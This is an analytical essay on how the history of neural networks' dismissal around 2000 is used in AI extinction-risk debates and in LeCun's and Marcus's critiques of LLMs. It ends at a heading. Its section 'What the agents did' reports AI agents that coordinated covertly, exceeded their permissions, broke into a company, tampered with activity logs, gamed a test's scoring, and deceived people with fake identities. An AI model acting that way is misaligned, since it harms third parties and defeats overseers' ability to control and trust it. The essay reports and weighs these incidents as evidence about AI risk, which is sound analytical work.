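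This reply is fair as far as it goes, because the argument that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous doesn't depend on how anyone builds it. But the mistake had consequences, because people who expect another method to win will spend years on safety research for that method. The method may also affect the danger. One reader answered Branwen that language models had turned out more human-like, and more like a machine that only answers questions, than the early writers had imagined. Branwen accepted the first claim but rejected the second.

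Advocates who defend the early risk writers with this reply also weaken their own use of the exclusion story against the mainstream, perhaps without noticing. If Yudkowsky can misjudge neural networks and still be right about the danger, then judging methods and judging dangers are separate skills. A researcher who rejected neural network papers in 2000 can then be right about the danger too, and advocates can't discredit doubters by pointing to their record on neural networks.

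### Reasons for doubting extinction

Many critics say they have reasons to doubt that AI will cause human extinction, and that nobody has shown those reasons to be a prejudice. Marx grants that Hinton made important contributions to his field but denies that this makes him a guide to the social consequences. Marx says Hinton falls for the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to see human traits in a program, by reasoning that artificial networks must work like brains because they were modelled on them. ELIZA was a simple chatbot of the 1960s that some users treated as a real therapist. Marx also cites the computational linguist Emily Bender, who says a chatbot's ability to produce text is no sign of meaning behind it, and the science fiction author Ted Chiang, who called the technology "autocomplete on steroids".

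The exclusion story has some force against this reason. Experts have several times underestimated what neural networks would be able to do, so a dismissal of danger that rests on a low estimate of their abilities deserves suspicion. Events have also made the question of meaning less important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them. Systems this capable can do damage whether or not they understand anything in Bender's sense.

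The charge of having dismissed neural networks does not fit other doubters. In August 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Las Vegas with Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, and Andrew Ng, who bet on larger networks in 2010. Li asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'*. Ng complained that the same people kept changing their story to stop others from releasing software for free. Neither was on the losing side in 2012, so pointing to the reviewers of 2000 does not discredit them. If early faith in neural networks earns credit, Li and Ng have earned it as well as Hinton. LeCun, another critic of such warnings, won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Still, Ng's complaint is about how people use the warnings, and a warning can be true even if it serves somebody's commercial interest.

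A different objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who make this point about discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Their argument is about priorities, so even someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could accept it.

The best reason for doubt is that extinction requires several things to go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between what an AI system can do, the influence it has in the world (through tools, money, institutional roles and people's reliance on it), and the failure of the controls meant to stop it. Even if a capable system gains influence and the controls fail, the result may be a severe catastrophe from which people recover. A researcher can therefore expect very capable AI, some of which misbehaves, and still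 think that human extinction is unlikely. This judgment differs from that of the reviewers who rejected neural networks in 2000, who were assessing whether a method would perform well on tasks they could measure.

### Is the field still dismissing the warning?

Both uses of the story depend on the assumption that most experts dismiss the danger. That assumption was hard to maintain by 2026. It was already doubtful in May 2023, when many well-known researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

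The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% at least 25%.

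AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences central to the story of neural networks' exclusion. So these researchers are the professional successors of the reviewers who rejected neural network papers, and about half of those who answered think there is at least a 10% chance of a permanent disaster.

The figures have weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited responded. The 51% comes from 1,489 answers, so it represents roughly 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, the true share is lower. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question before the discussion began. On the other hand,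 the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences and are the source of some of the gravest warnings. The question also combines extinction with loss of power, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% is about extinction.

Respondents who take a risk seriously may still put it below other worries. In the same survey, 83% found the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The survey's respondents also disagreed about what to do. When asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and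 29% the present one. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

In July 2026 more than 1,250 people, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes the letter as begging the American government to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes are more careful. In them, the signatories write that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development do not yet exist. A signatory could want that option without expecting extinction, so the letter is good evidence that people in the field are concerned, but it does little to support any particular probability of extinction.

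The paper by Chan and colleagues followed in September. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Chan and colleagues ask whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. They say a resulting loss of control could lead, "at the extreme", to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

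That argument depends largely on a quantity Chan and colleagues call r, which measures whether better AI researchers speed up progress faster than the remaining problems get harder. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. A study of three areas of AI research estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and list possible obstacles, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. None of this depends on who was right in the 1980s, and readers can dispute any of these points, which they cannot do with an appeal to Hinton's record.

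Hinton no longer says the field refuses to listen. He wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to think it may happen soon, as 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Other insiders have become blunter. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% but called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In a series of filmed interviews, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the organisation that made the series admits its sample is not representative.

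So the field is divided about the danger and does not dismiss it. This removes the argument's premise that most of the field holds one view and gives little room to the other. If concern about extinction keeps spreading until it becomes the expert consensus, the exclusion story could also work against advocates, because anyone who learned from it to distrust the consensus will have a reason to distrust the warning.

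### What the agents did

Since the summer of 2026 Hinton has had a better argument. In July, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their activity. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In the same weeks, according to Egan's (2026) CNN report *Godfather of AI*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

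Hinton told CNN that as these systems get smarter, they will show more complex intentions and more ability to escape control, and that people won't be able to contain them simply by outthinking them. The behaviour is also relevant to what he said in early 2025, before any of this happened, about agents that set sub-goals and seek more control. He had complained that experts regarded the danger as science fiction, and part of what they regarded that way has now happened.

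A break-in by agents is more direct evidence than the exclusion story. The reviewers of 2000 would have rejected the same papers whether or not AI was going to escape human control decades later, so their mistake is almost no evidence about whether it will. Reassurance that experts would give whatever the facts were is weak evidence for the same reason. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives odds of one to four (a 20% chance) that capable agents tend to slip out of their developers' control, and thinks incidents like these are three times as likely if they do as if they don't. The odds should rise to three to four, or about 43%. People will disagree about the factor of three, but they will be disagreeing about AI rather than about past reviewers.

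There are reasons to make that factor smaller. The agents were taking hacking tests, so their developers had asked them to hack, though not those targets. IBTimes UK reports that in Anthropic's case an outside partner had exposed live systems by mistake, and that Meta also blamed a faulty test set-up. The investigation of the OpenAI incident found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could beat it. They seized access that nobody had given them because it helped with the task, which fits Hinton's point about sub-goals but doesn't show that they were seeking power over anyone.

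The incidents are also evidence about only one step toward extinction, which is losing control of an AI system. They don't show that an escaped system could kill everyone, or that people could not recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, which is far short of extinction. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

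He is cautious about what the summer's incidents proved. In an interview with the *Guardian*, he compared them to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* and 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He expects a Chernobyl by the end of 2027, something like an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or stops the world's payment systems for a week. He said people would recover from it and that it would bring the world's leaders to their senses.

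## Critics of large language models: the new mainstream is shutting others out

LeCun, one of the three Turing Award winners, now complains that one kind of neural network, the LLM, is crowding out all other approaches. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for years, says the machine learning community made him unwelcome for opposing scaling. Neural network researchers, whom the exclusion story celebrates, now lead the mainstream, and critics like these accuse them of excluding others.

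### LeCun's complaint and his alternative

In January 2026, two months after leaving Meta, LeCun told the *New York Times* that a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, where everyone has to work on the same thing, left little room for other approaches that might be much more promising in the long term. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) reprints parts of the interview. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that by July he was describing Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging" because companies fear falling behind if they leave it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that he had already advised researchers in 2025 not to work on LLMs.

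LeCun's main objection is that LLMs cannot predict the effects of their actions. He wants to build "world models" instead, which take the current state of the world and a possible action and predict the state that will follow, as he explained in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of many sequences of actions and picking the sequence that came closest to its goal. He argues that an LLM does no such search and produces its answer piece by piece, with a fixed amount of computation for each piece.

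LeCun also told the *Times* that mistakes pile up as tasks get more complex. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But real systems can correct some of their mistakes. A program that writes code, for example, can run it and try again if it fails. Getting 99.9% of steps right would also raise the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to about 90%.

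LeCun's *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zürich, also compares how much data LLMs and children learn from. It puts the training text of a typical LLM at about 10^14 bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. The optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so a child takes in as much through the eyes by the age of four, after about 14,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-like intelligence. He is right that text is a small part of what most people learn from. But children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent, so counting bytes cannot show whether text alone is enough.

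LeCun has been trying to build world models for about 15 years and says he mostly failed for the first ten. He built his early programs to predict every pixel of the next frames of a video, which is impossible. If a camera turns slowly across a lecture hall, a program may correctly predict more seats, but it can't predict what the people in them look like. The programs averaged all the possibilities and produced a blur. His current design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the video into a more abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and predicts only that description.

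The results so far are modest. When LeCun's team showed a JEPA system a video in which a thrown ball disappeared, its prediction error rose sharply, and he takes this as a sign that the system had learned a little common sense. His systems can also plan simple tasks in simulated environments. But he says nobody has shown how to make a machine plan at several levels, the way a person decides to go to Paris, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to walk to the lift.

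LeCun's alternative is also a neural network that learns from data. He says his preferred way of training it mainly needs scaling up, which is roughly what believers in neural networks said about them in 2010. He disagrees with the mainstream about what a network should learn to predict, and from what data.

LeCun's verdict on LLMs also depends on what he counts as an LLM. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he says some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and does not consider such systems pure LLMs. He can therefore protect his claim by not counting an improved system as an LLM, just as supporters of scaling can stretch the word "scaling". He told the *Times* that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. That is hard to reconcile with the break-in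 that OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026, unless the agents were more than LLMs.

### Who makes the comparison with 2000

Commentators compare his situation to the earlier dismissal of neural networks more readily than LeCun does. *The Departure* (2025), a blog profile, says his warning carries weight because it comes from "someone who has been right before", when the rest of the world thought neural networks were a dead end. In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, Olson (2025) presents LeCun's departure from Meta as what happens to a leading scientist at a company desperate to catch up with the herd.

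LeCun's own account of his departure is milder. According to French Tech Journal, he said that Zuckerberg had backed his world-model project, but that in 2025 Meta's AI organisation turned to catching up on LLMs. The bigger issue, in his account, was that he expects world models to be used in industry, in places such as power plants and drug factories, and selling to industry is not Meta's business.

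LeCun comes close to comparing world models with neural networks in his conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. He says a published idea may take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. But he is arguing for open publication there and doesn't mention world models. In Zürich he recalled that a book by Seymour Papert had "basically killed the entire field of neural nets", then described how Papert defended simple learning machines ten years later. He did not compare today's LLM developers to Papert.

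Two of his remarks to Manyika conflict with the idea that experts cannot recognise a good idea. He recalls that practically every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning could improve speech recognition. He also defends peer review, which is usually blamed in accounts of exclusion. He says it is imperfect and feels brutal but can stop researchers from fooling themselves, and that he has seen ideas rise through company laboratories because nobody challenged them.

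### Marcus and the cost of dissent

Marcus published his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written after the NeurIPS conference of late 2025, he says he was attacking the idea that scaling LLMs would be enough to reach general intelligence. He had predicted that they would never be reliable enough, and that even with more data they would go on inventing facts, reasoning badly and failing on unusual cases. He writes that the campaign "nearly cost me my career" and that the machine learning community has "unwelcomed" him since.

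Marcus does not name a job, grant or publication that he lost. Hinton's complaint about Toronto was more specific because he named the candidate the department turned down and the reason it gave. Marcus has more than 90,000 newsletter subscribers, so he can reach the public. Hostile colleagues can still damage a career, but without details it is hard to tell whether they shut his ideas out or argued with him fiercely in public.

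Marcus wants researchers to develop neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A network might, for example, turn a written problem into an equation for a symbolic program to solve. He argues that AI researchers have forgotten something the field's founders cherished, and need to learn from how people reason and represent concepts.

If "hitting a wall" meant that progress would stop, the title looks wrong now that AI systems write most of their developers' code. Marcus's narrower claim, that scale alone would not be enough, is still open because developers have changed other things besides scale. He acknowledged in 2022 that scaling might be better than anything else available at the time.

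Marcus says the field has now vindicated him. His evidence is that major figures at NeurIPS have come to share his doubts, and that most businesses see little return from generative AI. The business results are weak evidence about intelligence, because a company can also get a poor return by using a good tool badly. The appeal to NeurIPS is awkward because he also says the same community was wrong to reject him. Marcus could answer that experts who give up a view they have invested in are more believable than experts who defend it. That answer is reasonable, but it still relies on expert opinion.

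Marcus cites Rich Sutton, among others, whose keynote talk, Marcus says, expressed serious concerns about the current approach. Sutton's doubts are notable because supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. But he is an uncomfortable ally for Marcus, because he warned researchers in that essay against building human knowledge into their programs, while Marcus wants to bring in cognitive scientists and borrow from the human mind.

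Marcus and LeCun also disagree about the alternative to LLMs. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus agrees that researchers need world models but calls JEPA an inadequate way to build them. He points out that a reasonably large team at Meta had worked on it for several years with "not a whole lot to show for it". In an open letter, he also charged that in 2015 LeCun thought big deep networks were all anyone needed. If that is right, LeCun once belonged to the consensus that Marcus was fighting. LeCun says he has doubted LLMs from the beginning, which could also be true, since LLMs came later.

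### What neglect means

The argument works only if the alternatives are neglected in funding, publication or attention. World models did not fit that description well in 2026.

In March LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI was less than three months old and that investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. Around 2000, by contrast, Bengio had trouble persuading even his own students to work on neural networks.

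Publication is not obviously a problem either. LeCun has recently published at NeurIPS itself. He told his Zürich audience that JEPA was gaining popularity and that about 1,700 papers on Google Scholar mentioned it by its full name. Some may do so only to criticise it, but a taboo subject would be unlikely to attract so many papers.

LeCun can reply that the share of funding is what matters. He told the audience at Brown that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in it was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence. AMI's funding is less than 1% of that amount. Whether 1% is too little depends on how likely world models are to succeed, which is what the two sides disagree about. But a small share of an enormous budget can still pay for a serious attempt, which researchers around 2000 would have welcomed.

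A better reply is that one famous founder's funding is weak evidence about anyone else. Investors may have been backing LeCun's Turing Award as much as his idea, and he has that award because neural networks succeeded. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* mentions two other companies working on world models. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs also raised $1 billion. The much less well-known SpAItial raised $13 million in its first round, about one-eightieth of AMI's first round.

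Still, less famous researchers are moving in the same direction. The Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise funding. If he was even half right, companies were starting to follow one another toward world models, as they had with LLMs.

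University research is harder to assess. LeCun told Manyika that the industry "corralls" its researchers, and that academics have more freedom but must raise money from programmes that a funding agency has decided are critical. This is a plausible worry about research funding in general, but it doesn't show that agencies, hiring committees or reviewers now turn away good work because it isn't about LLMs. To find out, someone would have to compare the success rates of applications and papers of similar quality on LLMs and on other topics. Simard and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind at NIPS in 2000, although they gave no figures. LeCun and Marcus offer nothing as specific. Neurosymbolic AI may well be more neglected than world models, but Marcus's testimony is not enough to show it.

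Commercial success also doesn't rule out scientific neglect, since neural networks were earning money while researchers were losing interest in them. Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun's cheque-reading system at one point handled 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. AMI is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of investment but a product still a long way off.

LeCun says companies stay with LLMs because they are afraid of falling behind their rivals. An executive with that fear could think world models promising and still spend the money on LLMs. The reviewers of 2000 were not in a commercial race, and many of them thought other learning methods were better. If LeCun is right about the cause, today's companies are not repeating the reviewers' mistake, and giving less weight to expert opinion would do little to change what they work on. Someone would have to be willing to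 work outside the race, which is roughly what LeCun has done by basing AMI in Paris and, for now, keeping it off the American west coast.

### The same history on both sides

Supporters of scaling say that experts were wrong to doubt neural networks, so people should not bet against larger ones. Critics of LLMs can say that the experts' mistake in 2000 was to follow a fashion, and that people should therefore listen to those whom the present fashion leaves out. Both sides can agree on everything that happened at NIPS and still disagree about who now occupies the place of the excluded researchers, so the history alone cannot support one side over the other.

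Supporters of scaling must assume that today's LLM developers are the successors of the excluded neural network researchers because of the method they use. Neural networks improved with more computation and data, and so have LLMs. On this reading, popularity doesn't matter, so the comparison can hold even though companies with hundreds of billions of dollars are not outsiders. But supporters must also show that the improvement will continue until it reaches general intelligence, and they can't do that by pointing to the reviewers' mistake.

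Critics of LLMs need the premise that researchers working on other approaches are the true successors to neural network researchers because most of the field now gives their work little room, as it once did neural networks. This resemblance is easy to find and is weak evidence on its own, because a field also gives little room to bad ideas. A critic must also show that the idea itself resembles neural networks as they were in 2000 in some respect.

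LeCun can argue that JEPA is in a similar position to neural networks before researchers had enough computing power. It is a general method of learning from data, and the newest way of training it can run on a single graphics processor and has yet to be tried at large scale. Marcus has a harder case to make, because the first people who dismissed neural networks favoured explicit symbols, and symbolic AI had decades of support. He can answer that a hybrid of networks and symbols is different and has not had its chance. Whether either man is right depends on how well these methods work, and the history of neural networks gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

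AMI now has the money to test LeCun's premise by training much larger world models and seeing whether they plan better than LLMs do, but the answer may take a while. LeCun told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence.

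## Were the sceptics wrong on the evidence they had?

People who tell the exclusion story tend to make three charges at once against the researchers of 2000: that their belief was false, that they had no good reason for it, and that they kept out the work that would have corrected them. Each charge needs its own evidence. Even if the belief was false, it may have been reasonable if the evidence against it was thin at the time. And keeping opposing work out would have been unfair even if the belief was true.

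Results since 2012 can show only whether the sceptics' beliefs about neural networks were false. The argument from the exclusion story also requires that they judged the evidence they had badly. If their mistake was reasonable given thin evidence, it doesn't show a lasting fault, so it gives no reason to expect one in the field's judgements today.

### The case for support vector machines

If one class of dots forms a cluster and the other forms a ring around it, no straight line can separate them. But if each dot's squared distance from the centre is added as an extra number, a single cut-off on that number can. In the mid-1990s, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues used a picture like this in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* to explain the idea behind the support vector machine (SVM). The kernel in effect gives every example many extra numbers, so that a flat boundary can often separate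 the classes. *Support-Vector Networks*, which presented the method as a new type of learning machine, claimed that this boundary has properties that "ensure high generalization ability", meaning good performance on examples the program has not seen.

The SVM's best-known advantage was in training, which adjusts a program's weights to reduce its error. An SVM's error has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same machine. A neural network's error has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Because training starts from random weights, two runs can end in different networks, and a researcher whose network does badly can't easily tell whether the idea was poor or the starting point unlucky.

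The guarantee covers only finding the best weights for the kernel that the researcher picked in advance, and that kernel may not suit the problem. But it removed one large source of doubt from every experiment.

SVMs also had the clearer theory. Researchers at the time tried to match a program's capacity, roughly the number of values it can adjust, to the amount of data. A program with too much capacity can memorise its training examples and learn nothing general. Neural networks seemed to break this rule. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a network with about 123,300 weights on only 60,000 images, yet it misread just 1.6% of new digits. They called the success of such oversized networks "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that training begins with small weights, which make a large network behave like a much simpler one, and that its capacity grows only as the weights do. They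 added that the field needed a better theory.

So the people who built the networks could not explain why they worked, while users of SVMs had an explanation for their own method. But a careful reader could also have concluded that the theory might be missing something, because networks that were far too big according to the theory kept doing well. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the SVM, co-wrote that paper, so the anomaly was known on the SVM side too.

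Neural networks also had more settings to tune. An SVM user had to choose a kernel and a few settings, while someone building a network had to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the size of the random starting weights, how far to move the weights at each step and when to take smaller steps. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, whose 2003 paper on handwriting recorded the disfavour of networks at NIPS, wanted to show that tuning was easier than people thought. They left out most of the specialised tricks in the literature after finding that these didn't help, and suggested that some of the tricks had only been ways to cope with slow computers.

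The same paper mentions a less obvious difficulty, that a network with a mistake in its program may still give reasonable results. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects several stories of this kind. In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow's group finished a learning machine the night before a technical meeting and showed it sorting some very complex patterns. They later discovered that about a quarter of its circuits were defective. This tolerance of faults is useful in a machine, but it makes failure hard to interpret. A newcomer who got mediocre results might have had a bug, and would naturally have blamed the method.

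Finally, data sets were small. The Bell Laboratories group began with 1,200 digits written by 12 of the researchers' friends. Its next collection, from American postal codes, had 7,064 digits for training and 2,007 for testing. The researchers felt "starved for training data", and when their error rate fell towards 3%, or about 60 mistakes on the test set, they stopped trusting comparisons based on so few errors. With only a few thousand examples, a very flexible method is unlikely to perform at its best, and one that strictly limits its complexity is a sensible choice.

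Researchers could find these reasons persuasive without being prejudiced against neural networks. But most of them are reasons to expect SVMs to do better, and by 2000 researchers could also test whether they did.

### What the digits showed

The MNIST digits allow the fairest comparison, since both camps tested their programs on the same 10,000 images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists published results by year and method. The table converts its percentages into the number of images each program got wrong. Most programs in the table were also trained on distorted copies of the original training images.

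| Year | Method | Extra help in training | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Convolutional network | None | 95 |
| 1998 | Convolutional network | Distorted images | 80 |
| 1998 | Convolutional networks, several combined | Distorted images | 70 |
| 1998 | SVM | Distorted images | 80 |
| 2002 | SVM | Digits straightened, then shifted by up to two pixels | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and slants | 60 |
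| 2003 | Convolutional network | Elastic distortions that imitate an unsteady hand | 40 |

The 1998 networks come from *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues. The 2002 SVM is by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf, and the 2003 networks are by Simard and colleagues.

When the NIPS organisers made their remark about titles in 2000, a single network and the best SVM had each made 80 errors, and a combination of networks had made ten fewer. These results gave no grounds for saying that neural networks had lost or won. The SVM took the lead two years later, and the network regained it the year after that.

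The later lead was real but small. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, compared the 2003 network's 42 individual errors with those of the 2002 SVM. He drew many new test sets at random from the original images and counted how often each program did better. The network did better in about 96% of them, which just passes the usual test for statistical significance.

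But another SVM in Keysers's list, from Hitachi, also had an error rate of 0.42%, thanks to careful preparation of the images. A program that looked for the most similar stored digits, while allowing each pixel to shift slightly, got 0.54%. Keysers, who had helped to develop that program, chose its settings on a different collection and ran it on MNIST only once, which makes its result unusually trustworthy. He concluded that the choice of learning method mattered less than how a program handled variation in handwriting.

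In 2006 he saw only a slight advantage for the neural network, which he mentioned while discussing a comparison decided by a few dozen digits. The network's training passes over the data many times, and each pass can use freshly distorted images, so the 2003 network was trained on about 1,000 variants of every original digit. DeCoste and Schölkopf added 13 variants of each of the examples nearest the boundary. In hindsight this advantage looks like the most important part of the comparison, since later networks won by learning from far more data than rival methods could use.

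A sceptic could also fairly object that a convolutional network is not a neutral test of learning from data, because its designers build in the knowledge that a stroke means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Ordinary networks without this knowledge did much worse. LeCun and colleagues list one with 300 units between input and output that misread 4.7% of the digits, while an SVM with a standard kernel misread 1.4% of the same unprocessed images. A researcher who tried both in the late 1990s without adapting either to images would have seen the network make about three times as many mistakes.

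Most of that gap turned out to come from the training. In 2003 Simard and colleagues reduced the error rate of an ordinary network with 800 units to 1.6% without training it on distorted images. They used a different measure of error, which made training faster, and their computers were about 30 times as fast as those available eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes over the data. The off-the-shelf comparison had been unfair to neural networks, but that was hard to know in the late 1990s.

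Handwriting recognition was also in commercial use by then. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that their cheque-reading system, which combined convolutional networks with other components, was processing several million cheques a day. Anyone who said in 2000 that neural networks did not work contradicted a published commercial result.

Some researchers knew this and still worked on other methods. In 2021 Lukas Biewald, interviewing Peter Norvig, recalled that around 2003 Daphne Koller, a leading machine learning researcher at Stanford, had told him that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but so ad hoc that "we shouldn't focus on it". Liu reprints the exchange. Biewald was recalling a remark made some 18 years earlier, but it fits the published figures well. By this account, Koller accepted the evidence but thought that success through special-purpose engineering was weak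 evidence about the method's future.

Norvig partly agreed. He remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of "sample number 347", which he called over-tuning to the data. MNIST had no separate set of images for testing changes, so people could adjust their programs until they did well on the test itself. Keysers also warned about this. Norvig still thought people should have concluded from the result that neural networks were a good approach, because they were better than the alternatives at the time.

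### Thirty-one years of computing

Norvig had met neural networks two decades earlier, when his student group at Berkeley gave up on one that had not learned its task after a night and a day. Branwen works out what that failure was worth as evidence in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He assumes a good personal computer of about 1981 with an added arithmetic chip, which could do 50,000 operations a second:

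50,000 operations per second × 172,800 seconds (two days) ≈ 8.6 billion operations

A graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 9.7 trillion operations of the same kind per second. It would have finished the students' whole experiment in about 0.9 milliseconds. Branwen gives 0.8 because he rounds the number of operations down.

Norvig guessed that the students' network would have found an answer in about five seconds on a modern computer. In five seconds, that computer's graphics processor does 48.5 trillion operations, which would have taken the 1981 machine about 31 years. Even if his guess is ten times too high, the students would have had to wait about three years, so they were right to stop.

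Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) named this kind of failure. An idea wins the lottery if it suits the computers and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals, and a good idea can lose for decades because the right machine does not exist. Neural networks are one of her main examples. They need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, most of which a machine could do at the same time, but ordinary processors were designed to carry out instructions largely one after another. Graphics processors, which companies developed for video games, do many such multiplications at once. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and another project that did the same task a year later with two cores and four graphics processors.

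Marvin Minsky ran into the same obstacle long before he became known as a critic of neural networks. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, which Liu quotes, he recalled hoping that a big enough network might learn to picture things in its head. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons". He could not afford to build such a machine, so he had no way to find out which was true.

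Limited hardware is a weaker excuse for the researchers of 2000. Branwen thinks the supercomputers of 1999 could have run far more intelligent programs than they did, and that nobody tried. Their owners reserved them for work such as physics simulations and would not have let anyone use one for years to work out how to train networks. If he is right, there was little evidence in 2000 partly because nobody with a large enough computer thought it worth gathering.

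The lottery also makes the later victory harder to interpret. If neural networks lost in 1981 for lack of suitable machines, they may have won in 2012 partly because suitable machines had arrived, and other methods may still lack theirs. In his public notebook on neural networks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi asks what would happen if an old-fashioned program for learning grammars, or even a file compression method, got as much computing power as a large language model. For the exclusion story, the answer matters less than the fact that the question is still open. Neural networks work extremely well at this scale, but that doesn't show that the methods people preferred in 2000 would have done badly with the same investment.

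### What the believers got wrong

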